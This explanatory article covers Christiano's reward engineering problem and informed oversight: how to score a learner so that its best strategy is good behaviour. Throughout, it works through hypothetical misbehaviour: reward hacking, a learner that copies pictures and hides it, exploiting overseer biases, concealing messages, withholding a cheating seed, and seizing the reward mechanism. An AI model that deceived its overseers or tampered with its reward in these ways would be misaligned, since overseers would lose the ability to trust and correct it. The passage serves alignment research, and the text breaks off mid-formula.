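# The reward engineering problem: how to reward an AI system so that it learns to do what we want

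## The question Christiano asked in 2016 and what it assumes

The reward engineering problem is part of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. It concerns systems that learn from a numerical score. The problem is how to compute that score so that the behaviour with the highest score is also the behaviour the people in charge would choose. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, posed it in a blog post on 30 May 2016 and later reissued the post in *Iterated Amplification*, a sequence on the AI Alignment Forum dated 29 October 2018.

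### Reinforcement learning and reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries something and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the system to make whatever led to high reward more likely. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares this to training animals with rewards and punishments. Nobody has to tell the system how to do the task. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, describes the hope that if a system gets reward only for doing what we want, maximising reward will accomplish what we want.

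The reward for a board game takes one line of code: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. A reward for teaching a simulated body to walk takes more thought. In the walker task from Gym-MuJoCo, a collection of simulated bodies for testing learning algorithms, the reward combines a term for survival, a term for moving forward and a penalty for control effort. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, uses this as its example of "manual reward engineering", and the phrase is often used in this sense today. If the designers get the terms wrong, the system may collect the reward without doing what they intended, which is called reward hacking. For example, a walker with too large a bonus for forward motion might learn to throw itself forward and fall.

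Christiano wanted to know how to train a system to behave well in open-ended settings, which is harder than training it to walk because there is no simple goal to write down. For example, no short formula defines an original picture or sensible career advice. A person can look at the result and judge it, but that judgment somehow has to be turned into a number.

### Where the name comes from

Christiano took the name from Daniel Dewey's paper "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle." It appeared in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, a collection of papers from a symposium that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held at Stanford on 24–26 March 2014.

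Christiano first used the term "reward engineering" for something rather different. Arbital's *Reward engineering* (2016), a note copied from his blog to that explanatory wiki, dates from 24 January of that year, four months before the post discussed here. It uses the term for replacing an objective that is hard to optimise with a more convenient stand-in, itself produced by machine learning. One of his examples is the generative adversarial network. Nobody can write a formula for "looks like a real photograph", so a second network learns to tell real photographs from generated ones, and the first network learns to fool it. Another is temporal difference learning, in which a system learns to predict its own later prediction instead of waiting for the outcome.

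Christiano thought this kind of research would matter for controlling AI because many of the objectives people care about are implicit or depend on human feedback that is expensive to collect. His simplest proposal in the note was to train one system to predict human judgements, then use its predictions in place of the actual judgements. In that case, he wrote, we have direct access to the objective we care about, and the only problem is that it is too expensive to evaluate often.

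In his January note, Christiano takes the objective as given and looks for a cheaper or smoother substitute. In his May post, he asks what the evaluation should be, even if money and time are unlimited. The two questions are easy to confuse because they share a name and an author, but answering the first does not answer the second, since even a perfect imitation of a human judge would repeat the judge's mistakes.

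Christiano also co-authored a related paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., June 2016), which listed five research problems about accidents in machine learning and traced some of them to a wrong objective function. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) framed the general problem as how to create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions. Christiano's question is narrower because it is only about the reward.

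### The problem as he stated it

In each episode, a learner A interacts with an environment and produces a transcript τ, a record of what A did. An evaluation process gives the transcript a reward r between 0 and 1. Training pushes A towards behaviour that earns more reward.

Christiano also assumes an overseer, H, that is smarter than A and makes good decisions. The evaluation process can call on H any number of times and use any other available tools. He asks how to carry out the evaluation so that A's optimal strategy is to make good decisions too.

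Let R be the evaluation, so that r = R(τ), and let π be a strategy that A might follow. Each π produces a distribution of transcripts and so has an expected reward, E[R(τ) | π]. The task is to find an R, built out of calls to H, such that any π with the highest expected reward is a good strategy by the overseer's standards.

The question depends mostly on the words "smarter" and "good", which Christiano puts in quotation marks and doesn't define. That seems forgivable, because H is included so that the engineer doesn't have to define good behaviour from scratch. H is assumed to make good decisions, whatever those are, and the engineer's job is to get A to make good decisions too. H doesn't have to be a human, although the letter suggests one.

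The post also gives a looser version of the requirement, that if A learns to get a high reward, we should be happy with how it behaves. This version is better for practical purposes. Suppose drawing an original picture earns 0.95 on average and tracing someone else's earns 0.94. The optimal strategy is honest, so the strict condition holds. But real training rarely reaches the optimum, and a learner that stops just short of it could easily be plagiarizing. A usable reward therefore has to be higher for good strategies than for bad ones by some margin.

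However, the reward does not have to be perfect. In a companion post on the more straightforward parts of reward engineering, Christiano suggests that it may be enough for the reward to capture our preferences as far as the learner can tell. If two outcomes have the same expected reward, the learner should be unable to predict which of them we would prefer. The learner would then be unable to anticipate any mistakes left in the reward, and so unable to exploit them. This requires much less than a complete theory of human values, and it helps explain why a smarter overseer looks so promising.

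### What he sets aside

Christiano leaves out the cost of evaluation. Unlimited calls to H could be prohibitively expensive, and he concedes that the evaluation he asks for may be infeasible as it stands. To reduce the cost, he relies on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the learner goes through many episodes and receives a true reward for only some of them. If one evaluation costs ten times as much as running one episode, then evaluating one episode in ten roughly doubles the total cost, and evaluating fewer costs less. Whether a learner can learn well from so few rewards is a separate research question, and roughly the one that the January note began with.

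Christiano also leaves out rare disasters. A system can earn a high average reward and still do something terrible once in a million episodes, and the case that matters may never come up in training. He calls this problem "learning with catastrophes" and treats it separately. So a full solution to reward engineering, as he defines it, would not by itself make a system safe enough to run a power station.

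The set-up also assumes, without much comment, that A can influence its reward only through the transcript being evaluated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* explains that standard reinforcement learning theory makes the same assumption by placing the mechanism that provides the reward outside the learner's environment. For a general-purpose agent this is false, because the computer that stores the reward is a physical object the agent might be able to reach. The policy that maximises long-term expected reward is then to seize the mechanism and award itself the maximum for ever. Christiano's problem is stated in terms of optimal strategies, and if tampering is possible, no choice of R makes the optimal strategy a good one. His companion post names the security of the evaluation as an additional question. It seems right to keep that question separate, but any answer to his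 main question depends on an answer to this one.

### An overseer smarter than the learner

Christiano's 2016 post assumes that the overseer, H, is smarter than the learner, A. He says he assumes this to keep the problem feasible. The assumption is easy to miss because the post's vocabulary of learners and overseers also fits the case where people supervise a machine smarter than they are, which is probably the most familiar worry in AI alignment.

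Christiano argues that reward engineering stays hard even when the overseer is smarter than the learner. This holds whether the overseer scores the learner's behaviour, the learner imitates the overseer, or an algorithm infers a reward function from the overseer's behaviour. The main reason is that a learner can have information about its own action that the overseer lacks, such as which picture it copied. A weaker overseer could hardly make the problem easier.

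But the people who train advanced AI systems will not always have a smarter overseer available. This causes problems when a decision's effects take a long time to arrive. Christiano's example is an agent that helps with basic science that will one day improve cancer treatment. In principle the reward could be human happiness, measured at the end, but no training process can wait forty years for each reward. The only real solution he sees is for the overseer to look at the action and any short-term results available, predict the rest, and score the action on that prediction. The reward then depends on the overseer's forecast of what will happen as well as its opinion of how good that would be.

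Rewarding the learner, A, according to the judgement of its overseer, H, tends to limit A to H's level. Suppose H expects research plan X to work better than plan Y and gives X 0.8 and Y 0.6, but A has evidence, which it can't share with H, that Y is better. A still earns more by proposing X. Training rewards A for predicting H's opinion, so wherever that opinion is wrong, A earns less by acting on better judgement. Christiano concludes that if H is a human, reinforcement learning will only ever produce human-level reasoning about long-term consequences and about what is good.

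The cap on the learner's competence comes from basing the reward on people's forecasts. In a board game, the rules compute the reward instead, so a learner can become far better than the people who built it. Christiano says only that the learner's competence is limited "in some sense", and the cap is looser than it first sounds. People can often recognise a good answer that they could never have found themselves, so a learner that searches through thousands of options may well beat its overseer at finding good ones. But the reward doesn't encourage the learner to judge which options are better more finely than the overseer can. That finer judgement hardly matters for a chess puzzle, but it could be most of what one wanted from the machine in a forty-year research programme.

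### Amplification, and where the reward comes in

Amplification is Christiano's proposal for getting a better overseer. A person can judge whether one short step of reasoning is sound. If many copies of an AI system each take such steps, and the person organises their work, the group may reason for longer and more carefully than the person could alone. The procedure alternates between building such a group and training a new system under its supervision.

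1. Begin with a person and an existing system of modest ability, A₀.
2. Give the person many copies of A₀ to work with. Faced with a hard question, the person splits it into parts, hands the parts to the copies and puts the answers together. The person and the copies are now a single overseer, H₀. This is the amplification step.
3. Let a new learner, A₁, attempt whole tasks by itself, and use H₀ to compute a reward between 0 and 1 for each transcript.
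4. Train A₁ on those rewards until it does quickly and alone roughly what H₀ does slowly. This is distillation.
5. Give the person copies of A₁ in place of A₀, which makes a stronger overseer, H₁, and go round again.

Suppose the task is to advise a town on whether to build a flood barrier. The person could not check a long engineering proposal alone in an afternoon. But one copy can check the cost estimates, another the rainfall records, and another what happened in towns that built something similar, and the person then weighs their reports. Meanwhile, A₁ produces a recommendation in one go, and the group decides how good it is.

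Distillation reduces the computation needed for each answer. If each overseer consults ten copies, an answer after five rounds takes ten calls to the latest system. Without distillation, each copy would be a full group from the previous round, and the same answer would take 10⁵ calls to the original system.

Reward engineering enters at the third step, with H₀ as H and A₁ as A. This step also explains the odd-looking assumption of 2016. A₁ is learning to meet a standard that H₀ sets, so the overseer should stay ahead of the learner in each round. After enough rounds the learner may be far more capable than any human, and the assumption can still hold because the overseer has become more capable too. In *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano puts the reward post in a part called "What needs doing", next to posts on capability amplification and on learning with catastrophes. He describes that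 part as covering some of the scheme's black boxes and what it would take to fill them.

The loop needs a solution to the reward problem, at least in this form, only if distillation works by maximising a reward. In 2016 Christiano thought that if we can't solve reward engineering in practice, we probably can't train robustly beneficial reinforcement learning agents at all. He also believed that a solution could be used to attack the whole problem of aligning AI with human values. The second claim is more ambitious and depends heavily on amplification. The 2016 post assumes that the overseer is smarter than the learner, but someone still has to show that a person with many modest assistants is smarter than the next learner.

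The loop also makes mistakes more harmful. If H₀ gives high rewards to recommendations that only look sound, A₁ will learn to produce them, and copies of A₁ will do the checking in the next round. H₁ may then be smarter than H₀ but make worse decisions, which would violate the assumption in Christiano's problem that the overseer is both smart and good.

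## Three ways to compute the reward and where each fails

Christiano knew of three basic ways to turn H's abilities into a reward for A. In direct supervision, H scores A's transcripts and A learns to get high scores. In imitation learning, H does the task too, and A earns reward for producing transcripts that resemble H's. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses H's behaviour on the task to infer the reward function that H seems to be maximising, then scores A with that function. Christiano thought all three were promising but found serious problems with each.

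### Direct supervision and the copied picture

Under direct supervision, H looks at a transcript and estimates how good it is. In some settings, H could compare two transcripts instead of grading one.

This works if H is better informed than A about what is good. If H knows everything relevant that A knows, then A can't predict H's mistakes, so A's best guess at the score is also its best guess at the action's true quality. If g is the true quality of an action and h is H's estimate of it, then E[h | what A knows] = E[g | what A knows].

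An overseer does not automatically meet this condition by being smarter than the learner. In Christiano's counterexample, the learner A has to draw a picture in a setting where originality matters a lot. A takes an existing picture and changes a few details, which requires looking at only one picture. To be sure that the result is original, H would have to consider every picture that A might have copied.

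Suppose there are ten million such pictures and H has time to compare A's work with ten thousand of them, chosen at random. H then catches a copy once in a thousand attempts. If A's own drawing would earn 0.7, and an altered copy would earn 0.9 if undetected and 0 if detected, copying earns 0.899 on average, and A learns to copy. A smarter H would choose which pictures to check better than at random, and an H with unlimited time could check all ten million, but no real training run could do that for every drawing.

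The computation that produced an action is evidence about how good the action is, and H may not have that evidence even though A does. Similarly, a professor marking an essay knows far more about the subject than the student, but only the student knows where the essay came from.

The natural remedy is transparency, which lets H see how A arrived at its action. This is easy if A uses an attention mechanism, a component that selects which parts of the input to use, because the engineers can tell H which painting A looked at. But A may have memorised the painting during training and stored it in the network's weights, in which case the attention mechanism would not show that A used it. Christiano also suggests training A to explain its actions, though this has its own difficulties.

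Transparency might also solve a second problem, which is that H may have biases or blind spots and A may find actions that exploit them. Christiano hopes that such attacks work only when H doesn't know how A chose the action. Suppose H overrates any picture with a sunset in it. If H could see that A added a sunset for that reason, H could mark the picture down.

That seems plausible when A has reasoned its way to the attack, but less so when A learned to exploit the flaw through training. If A is rewarded thousands of times for drawing sunsets, it might learn to draw them without representing anything about H's weakness. H could then inspect every step of A's reasoning and find only a preference for sunsets.

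### Imitation and the block tower

As Christiano explains in *Against mimicry*, imitation is appealing for safety because a system that does only what its user would do won't plan to take over the world unless the user would. But this assurance depends on A being able to do what H does.

Suppose the task is to build a tower of blocks. H builds quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time. A is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it builds quickly. We would like A to build slowly, because it could then build a sound tower. But H never builds slowly, so A has no example of slow building to imitate.

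The most plausible method of training an imitator in 2016 was the generative adversarial network. A discriminator learns to tell H's transcripts from A's, and A gets reward for fooling it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, worked out what an ideal discriminator does. If H produces a transcript x with probability p_H(x), and A produces it with probability p_A(x), the best possible score is

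D(x) = p_H(x) / (p_H(x) + p_A(x)).

This is the probability that x came from H, given that the discriminator sees equally many transcripts from each. The tower gives these scores if A always builds fast:

| Transcript | H's probability | A's probability | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, tower stands | 0.99 | 0 | 1 |
| Fast, tower falls | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01/1.01, about 0.0099 |
| Slow, tower stands | 0 | 0 | 0 as soon as A tries it |

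A can't achieve the outcome in the top row. Of the other two outcomes, failing quickly earns a small reward and succeeding slowly earns none, so A learns to knock the tower over. If A switches to slow building half the time, the score for each fast failure rises to 0.01/0.51, about 0.02, so A has even more reason to fail quickly.

A different measure of resemblance doesn't necessarily help. *Against mimicry* describes a human who stacks blocks in three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time, and a robot that needs ten seconds. Under several natural definitions, the robot imitates the human best by always failing. With the 99% tower, A and H do the same thing 1% of the time if A always fails, and never if A always builds slowly. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, gives the same ranking. Measured from A's behaviour to H's,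 it is ln 100, about 4.6, if A always fails, and infinite if A ever builds slowly.

A sensible measure would probably count a slow tower as closer to a fast tower than a heap of blocks is. But it is much harder to tell which of two wrong answers to a question about tax law is closer to the right one, and a measure that could do this reliably would already contain most of what we wanted from H. Clumsiness is also only one reason A may fall short. Its network may be too small, it may have seen too little data, or its training may have got stuck. Christiano was mainly thinking of learners that have to imitate an amplified overseer, where a gap in ability is nearly guaranteed.

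### Meeting halfway

H could "dumb down" its behaviour so that A can copy it. But finding a way to do a task within A's abilities may be much harder than doing the task, since H would need to deeply understand what A can and can't do.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes using the discriminator to help H find one. Each round of the procedure goes as follows.

1. H and A both attempt the task.
2. The discriminator guesses which attempt came from which.
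3. H must always complete the task, but within that limit H tries to pass for A.
4. A tries to pass for H.

In the tower example, the discriminator soon learns that fast, successful building is a sign of H, so H slows down. A can then earn reward by imitating H's slow, successful building. Both end up building sound towers slowly, and the discriminator can't tell A from H.

In a related post, Christiano describes a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star and the learner can't. The discriminator learns that whoever collects a star is human, and a learner that spends its time chasing stars may score badly overall. The human can fix this by playing well without collecting stars.

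A can learn only what Christiano calls the "intersection" of its abilities and H's, which may be weaker than either. If H can only walk and A can only crawl, the intersection includes no way to move. The discriminator must also be good enough to tell success from failure, and H must be able to understand what lets it tell A and H apart, either from feedback over many attempts or from a discriminator that can explain its guesses. The advantage is that A never optimises for any result in the outside world, because all of that optimisation happens in H's decisions about how to do the task. Christiano likes this because it makes a carefully engineered catastrophe less likely, but he writes in the 2016 post that it is "not at all clear" whether the procedure can work.

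Engineers who train small language models on the output of large ones face a similar mismatch, which they call the capacity gap. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) cites earlier findings that students don't always learn best from the strongest teacher's reasoning, but it treats the gap's practical importance as an open question. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) reformats the teacher's reasoning to suit the student, partly because small models may learn more from shorter and simpler chains of reasoning. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) trains the teacher itself to move towards what the student can approximate. Doing this in the obvious way made the teacher's own reasoning collapse, so the method uses reinforcement learning instead, and the students then did better on a range of reasoning tests. This gives some support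 to the idea that a demonstrator should adapt to its imitator, but these teachers are adapting to improve test scores on problems with known answers, which is much easier than what Christiano had in mind.

### The copied picture again

Even a learner with all of H's abilities might not learn to imitate H properly. Suppose H draws original pictures and A copies existing ones. To detect this, the discriminator would have to consider every picture A might have copied, which is the same difficulty H had as a supervisor. If it can't tell copies from originals, both score the same, and the reward gives A no incentive to draw original pictures.

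With direct supervision, one could at least try to show H how A made the picture. A discriminator can't be given a record of A's internal state, because it has to distinguish A's transcripts from H's, and H's thinking doesn't leave the same kind of record. With that record, it would identify A every time, even when A had drawn something original, so the reward would no longer favour originality. Christiano concludes that the problem looks harder for imitation than for direct supervision. He suggests looking for alternatives to adversarial training, but in 2016 he knew of none that could plausibly scale to general behaviour in complex environments.

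Adversarial imitation has since worked well on language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminator to tell a student model's answers from its teacher's and used the discriminator's output as the student's reward. A student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat responses. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the reward in this method depends explicitly on the student's current behavior, as in the tower calculation, and that also training the discriminator on the student's older answers makes the reward steadier. Neither result is very relevant to the copied picture, because the discriminator receives only the text of an answer and the evaluation measures only whether the answer is good.

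### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning is meant to infer what H wants from H's behaviour, so that A can pursue it in its own way. For example, if A knew that H wanted a standing tower, it could build one slowly. But H's behaviour may reveal very little about what H wants in situations that H never encounters.

Suppose H always builds a perfect tower quickly. One possible reward function assigns 1 to a perfect fast tower, 0.9 to a sound slow one and 0.2 to a wobbly fast one. Another swaps the last two values. H's behaviour fits both equally well. But A can't build the perfect tower, so it has to choose between the slow one and the wobbly one, which H has never had to do.

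H's mistakes might reveal more, but they have to be interpreted. *Alignment Newsletter 38* points out that inferring someone's goals from flawed behaviour requires accounting for their systematic biases, and that an impossibility result is an obstacle to this. If a person loses at chess, the moves alone don't show whether they are bad at chess or wanted to lose.

Christiano would rather ask H questions, but the algorithm then needs a model of how H believes its statements relate to its goals, and nobody can observe that relationship directly. Existing methods such as maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning avoid this problem by fitting a simple model to H's behavior. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the human and the machine as partners when only the human knows the goal, addresses the problem directly, but Christiano thought that many problems remained open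 in that approach.

He considers a different problem more serious. If the algorithm has learned a function that takes a transcript and returns a reward, that function is effectively a direct supervisor. It gives the copied picture a high score because it detects nothing wrong with it.

The alternative is a reward function that scores possible worlds instead of transcripts. It would give a low score to a world in which A copied the picture and a high score to a world in which A drew an original one, even if the two pictures looked equally good. A would use its own knowledge to work out which world each action leads to. If A knew it was copying, this would count against the action, and H wouldn't have to detect the copying.

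But this only works for a learner that keeps an explicit model of the world, in terms the reward function can use, and chooses actions using that model. Many reinforcement learning systems go more or less directly from observation to action. If the most effective systems work that way, insisting on a world model could mean accepting a weaker learner. Christiano suggests either hoping that powerful agents will have a suitable design anyway or doing research to make such designs competitive. Without one of these, he finds direct supervision more promising, and thinks inverse reinforcement learning might help A work out what H values.

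### Six easier difficulties

In the companion post, "Thoughts on reward engineering", Christiano sets these problems aside and discusses six that he considers relatively straightforward. They are straightforward only as questions about the reward, and the learning problems that remain may be very hard.

- Long time horizons: the reward has to include the overseer's predictions, as in the cancer research example.
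- Inconsistency and unreliability: people give noisy and contradictory judgements, especially when asked for a number.
- Normative uncertainty: the learner is unsure what the overseer values and needs a common yardstick, such as a dollar or a minute of the user's time, to weigh the possibilities.
- Widely varying reward: some decisions matter 1¢ and others $10,000. Training can show the learner an important kind of decision 100 times as often and divide its reward by 100, which keeps the total right and the individual rewards manageable.
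- Sparse reward: nearly every string of letters is a terrible email, so the learner needs hints early on, such as partial credit or demonstrations. Training should phase these out in favour of the true reward.
- Complex reward: evaluations are expensive, so the learner has to manage with few of them.

Christiano suggests replacing the score with a comparison when judgements are unreliable. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether Alice should have a cup of coffee. It is better to ask directly which option is preferable and by how much than to estimate her happiness a year from now with and without the coffee and subtract. If each estimate is off by 5 points and the coffee makes a difference of 0.01, the errors are far too large for the subtraction to reveal that difference.

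Let C(a, a′) be the overseer's answer when comparing actions a and a′. It is positive if a is better, and it must be antisymmetric, so that C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). Two agents then play a zero-sum game in which one proposes a and receives C(a, a′), while the other proposes a′ and receives C(a′, a).

The game gives sensible results even if the overseer's preferences are circular. Suppose the overseer slightly prefers the bus to the train, the train to the bicycle and the bicycle to the bus, each by the same amount, and prefers all three to walking. No option beats every other, so "choose the best" has no answer. At the equilibrium of the game, each agent proposes the bus, the train and the bicycle a third of the time each and never proposes walking. Christiano's guarantee is that the agent won't do anything unambiguously worse than another option it could think of. One complication is that the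 overseer would like to see the short-term results of both actions before comparing them, but usually only one can happen, as when Alice must either drink the coffee or not.

Alignment researcher Rohin Shah was less sure that all six were easy. In *Alignment Newsletter #43* (2019), he worried that a yardstick gives too much weight to any possible set of values on which the yardstick is worth little. For example, if dollars might be worthless to the user, then under that possibility everything else is worth an enormous number of dollars, and the learner would act mostly on that possibility. Christiano had noticed this too and recommended a yardstick with a stable value, such as a basket of goods. Shah also doubted that anyone can show the learner more high-stakes decisions without knowing in advance which decisions those are, and he suspected that a few expensive evaluations may not contain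 enough information to determine the true reward.

### Which approach to pursue

Christiano ended the 2016 post with three directions for research. The first was to train systems to produce the extra information that would make direct supervision reliable. The second was to find new objectives for imitation learning and generative modelling. The third was to experiment with meeting halfway, or with other practical ways of producing demonstrations that a learner can copy. He thought safe reinforcement learning probably depended on solving the reward engineering problem, but he was optimistic because people could start on both theoretical and experimental work immediately.

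In another issue of his newsletter, Shah favours direct supervision combined with semi-supervised techniques and work on robustness. He considers examples like the copied picture the strongest argument that any solution to alignment needs transparency. He finds the case against imitation and inverse reinforcement learning quite strong, because both have problems even when the overseer is smarter than the learner.

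Shah thinks iterated amplification needs a solution to the reward engineering problem if people build it with current systems, which would distil by maximising a reward. The problem might not need solving if AI moved away from optimisation or if people built AI by another method, but he expects a good way of computing rewards to be very useful even then.

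## How a smarter overseer can still be misled, and attempts to inform it

Direct supervision needs an overseer who knows whatever the learner knows about the quality of its action. Christiano had worked on this requirement in two posts a few months before the reward engineering post. He asked how much better than the learner the overseer has to be in "Adequate oversight" (21 February 2016), and looked at why a smarter overseer may still not know enough in "The informed oversight problem" (1 March 2016).

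### When better information is enough

Suppose that A and H are ideal Bayesians. They reason perfectly, start from the same beliefs and change them only when they get new evidence. Let f(a) be how good action a really is. H has evidence E⁰ and gives a reward equal to its best estimate, 𝔼⁰[f(a) | E⁰]. A has evidence E¹ and doesn't know exactly what H has seen, so it chooses the action that maximises

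Σ 𝔼⁰[f(a) | E⁰] · P¹(E⁰ | E¹),

where the sum runs over everything H might have seen. For each possibility, A takes the score H would give and multiplies it by the probability that H has seen that evidence. The total is the score A expects.

If H has seen everything A has seen, this total equals A's own best estimate of f(a). Suppose a plan is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and A's evidence gives it a 60% chance of working. If H has the same evidence plus a test result that shows whether the plan works, H will give it either 1 or 0. A therefore expects 0.6, which is what it thinks the plan is worth. But if only A has the test result, and the plan failed the test, H still gives the plan 0.6, so A is rewarded for a plan it knows to be worthless.

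If H and A are ideal Bayesians, it is enough for H to be strictly better informed than A. Real agents also learn by thinking, and A does much of its thinking about an action it chooses itself. H may know more than A about any action that someone picks in advance and still know less about the one A picks, because reconstructing A's reasoning can take far more work than the original reasoning did.

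*Informed oversight*, a wiki entry by jessicat (2016), illustrates this with a Sudoku puzzle. A solves the puzzle and outputs only part of its solution. H is better at Sudoku and can find its own solutions, but most don't match A's partial one, so H can't tell whether A's numbers belong to any full solution. In another example from jessicat, A should produce cat pictures with no hidden messages. H can't detect such messages, so it has to give every cat picture the same score.

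In the Sudoku case, A could show H the rest of the grid, and would gain by doing so if it had solved the puzzle honestly. But an honest A has nothing comparable to show for a cat picture, because it would have to prove that the picture contains no hidden message.

Soon afterwards, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed informed oversight among eight research topics for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They asked how to train a reinforcement learner to take actions that help an intelligent overseer assess it accurately. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system failing to think of a particular strategy, such as a way to cheat.

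### A cheat that takes one query

Christiano's March post includes a toy model that measures thinking by the number of queries to an oracle, a black box that both agents can consult. In a small version of this model, the input x is 10 bits long.

A has to output a long string that matches x, and the oracle can confirm a match in one query. A can do this honestly by trying strings at random. Each has one chance in 2¹⁰ of matching, so A needs about 1,024 tries. But A can also send the oracle any 80-bit string, called a seed, and the oracle will immediately return a matching string. We don't want strings made this way, just as we didn't want the copied picture, but the string doesn't show how A got it.

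H would have to search 2⁸⁰ possible seeds, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, to expose the cheat by brute force. This would take about 38 million years at a billion queries a second. Even with a million times as many queries as an honest A, H would have less than a one in 10¹⁵ chance of finding the seed.

However, if A tells H the seed, which is short, H can confirm the cheat with one query. But A gets more reward by withholding the seed.

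jessicat describes a similar example using a one-way function, which is easy to compute and hard to reverse. H wants a string that A chose at random, not one that A made with the function. H could ask A to pick its string by a provably random procedure, which would solve this particular problem, but jessicat doubts that the trick generalises. Nobody can ask for a random cancer treatment.

### Paying for information

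An obvious response is to reward A for explaining its actions. A outputs an action and an explanation, and its reward is H's score plus λ times the informativeness of the explanation, where λ sets the weight of informativeness relative to the score.

Suppose A can do original work, copy and hide the copying, or copy and admit it. In this illustration, original work has an informativeness of 0 because A has no secret to reveal about it.

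| What A does | Score | Informativeness | Reward if λ = 0.3 | Reward if λ = 0.6 | Reward if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original work | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hidden copying | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Disclosed copying | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Hidden copying earns the most reward if λ is below 0.6, and disclosed copying earns the most if λ is above it. Original work never earns the most, because hidden copying always earns 0.2 more. Raising λ above 0.6 only makes the system copy openly, to earn the reward for disclosure.

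Christiano next proposed training the action and the explanation on separate objectives. The explanation earns reward only for informing H, and the action only for the score H gives after reading the explanation. If the explainer succeeds in informing H, H always learns about copying and gives it 0.2, while original work gets 0.6. The part of A that chooses the action should then choose original work.

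This improves on the sum, and later experiments that reward language models for honest self-reports use a similar separation. But Christiano was not satisfied with it, and it might fail because the part that chooses actions earns more whenever the explainer misses something, so training favours copying in ways the explainer can't describe. The two parts also have to share knowledge while keeping separate goals, which is difficult if they are one network. The original problem was also to find a single reward whose optimal strategy is the behaviour we want, and a system with two objectives doesn't have one.

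William Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, proposed letting the overseer, H, learn from past explanations. H scores each action before reading its explanation but remembers the explanations of earlier actions. The AI, A, earns the information bonus only for telling H something new.

With the same values and λ = 0.3, A earns 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 the first time it copies and admits it. The second time, H recognises the trick and gives a score of 0.2 with no bonus, so original work earns a higher reward. A has no reason to withhold information to reveal later because each action is a separate episode.

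This only works if the explanations generalise. "I copied picture 52" helps H with one picture, whereas "I take a picture from this archive and flip it left to right" helps H detect other copies made the same way. Saunders acknowledged that training would be harder, since A earns a high reward for each type of explanation only once. A may also learn to carry out a deception before it can explain it well, and until it can, H has no way to detect that anything is wrong. Deceptions that nobody can explain in a general way would remain a problem.

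### Rare detection with large penalties

H might not need to catch A often if it punishes A heavily enough. Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, took this idea from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a less certain punishment has to be more severe. Suppose cheating earns 1 if H misses it, and H catches it 1% of the time. With a penalty of P, the expected reward for cheating is

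0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × P,

which is negative if P is above 99. Honest work earns at least 0, so A does better by being honest.

For plagiarism, H would draw a random set of books from the library and compare A's essay with them. At least one possible set contains the books A copied, so H always has a chance of catching A. More generally, H draws a random piece of advice about what to check, which could be a set of books, a few locations in the record of A's memory, or a string of text that might explain how A is deceiving H. H penalises A if the advice exposes a forbidden action.

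The proposal's two main assumptions are that the engineers can describe a set of advice that always contains at least one piece exposing the cheat, and that A correctly understands how the modified reward works. Saunders warned that the first is hard to satisfy if the set includes every possible string, because some strings might persuade H that a safe action is forbidden.

The second assumption may be even more demanding. In the oracle model, a random guess at the seed succeeds with probability 2⁻⁸⁰, so the penalty has to be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, while ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent would never receive that penalty during training. An agent that understood the rule might still be deterred, but one that learned only by trial and error would try cheating, go unpunished every time and learn to keep doing it.

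Large penalties can also make an honest A too cautious. In an example from Saunders, A can write about Shakespeare or about an obscure blog post, and either essay might accidentally repeat something from a book A hasn't read. There are far more books about Shakespeare, so A chooses the blog post even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. A also has an incentive to prefer actions that would be hard to detect if they turned out to be forbidden.

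If H knew the probability p of detecting each offence, it could set the penalty at K/p. The expected penalty for an offence would then be K however easy it was to detect, so the expected penalty for an action would depend only on how likely the action was to be forbidden. Saunders considered it unrealistic to know p exactly and suggested using a low estimate. The penalty is then larger than necessary, so it still deters known offences but leaves some of the excessive caution.

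### An overseer who knows what the learner knows

In 2019 Christiano proposed a preliminary definition of the kind of overseer that informed oversight needs. He called the property "ascription universality". Roughly, an overseer has this property if we would trust its beliefs over any beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the AI it oversees.

We can find out what H believes by asking H, but asking A isn't enough because A may be hiding something. The definition therefore allows other ways of ascribing beliefs to A. We can treat A as pursuing a goal and work out which beliefs would make its choices sensible, or we can check how its output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a prime number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, it knows in some sense that the number is prime. But the method of ascription must not do the difficult reasoning itself, because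 a program that answers "yes" to everything doesn't know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

Let 𝔼 stand for our own expectations, 𝔼ᴴ for H's and 𝔼ᴬ for those ascribed to A. H's beliefs dominate A's if, for every bounded quantity X,

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼ᴴ, 𝔼ᴬ)] = 𝔼[𝔼ᴴ[X] | Φ(𝔼ᴴ, 𝔼ᴬ)],

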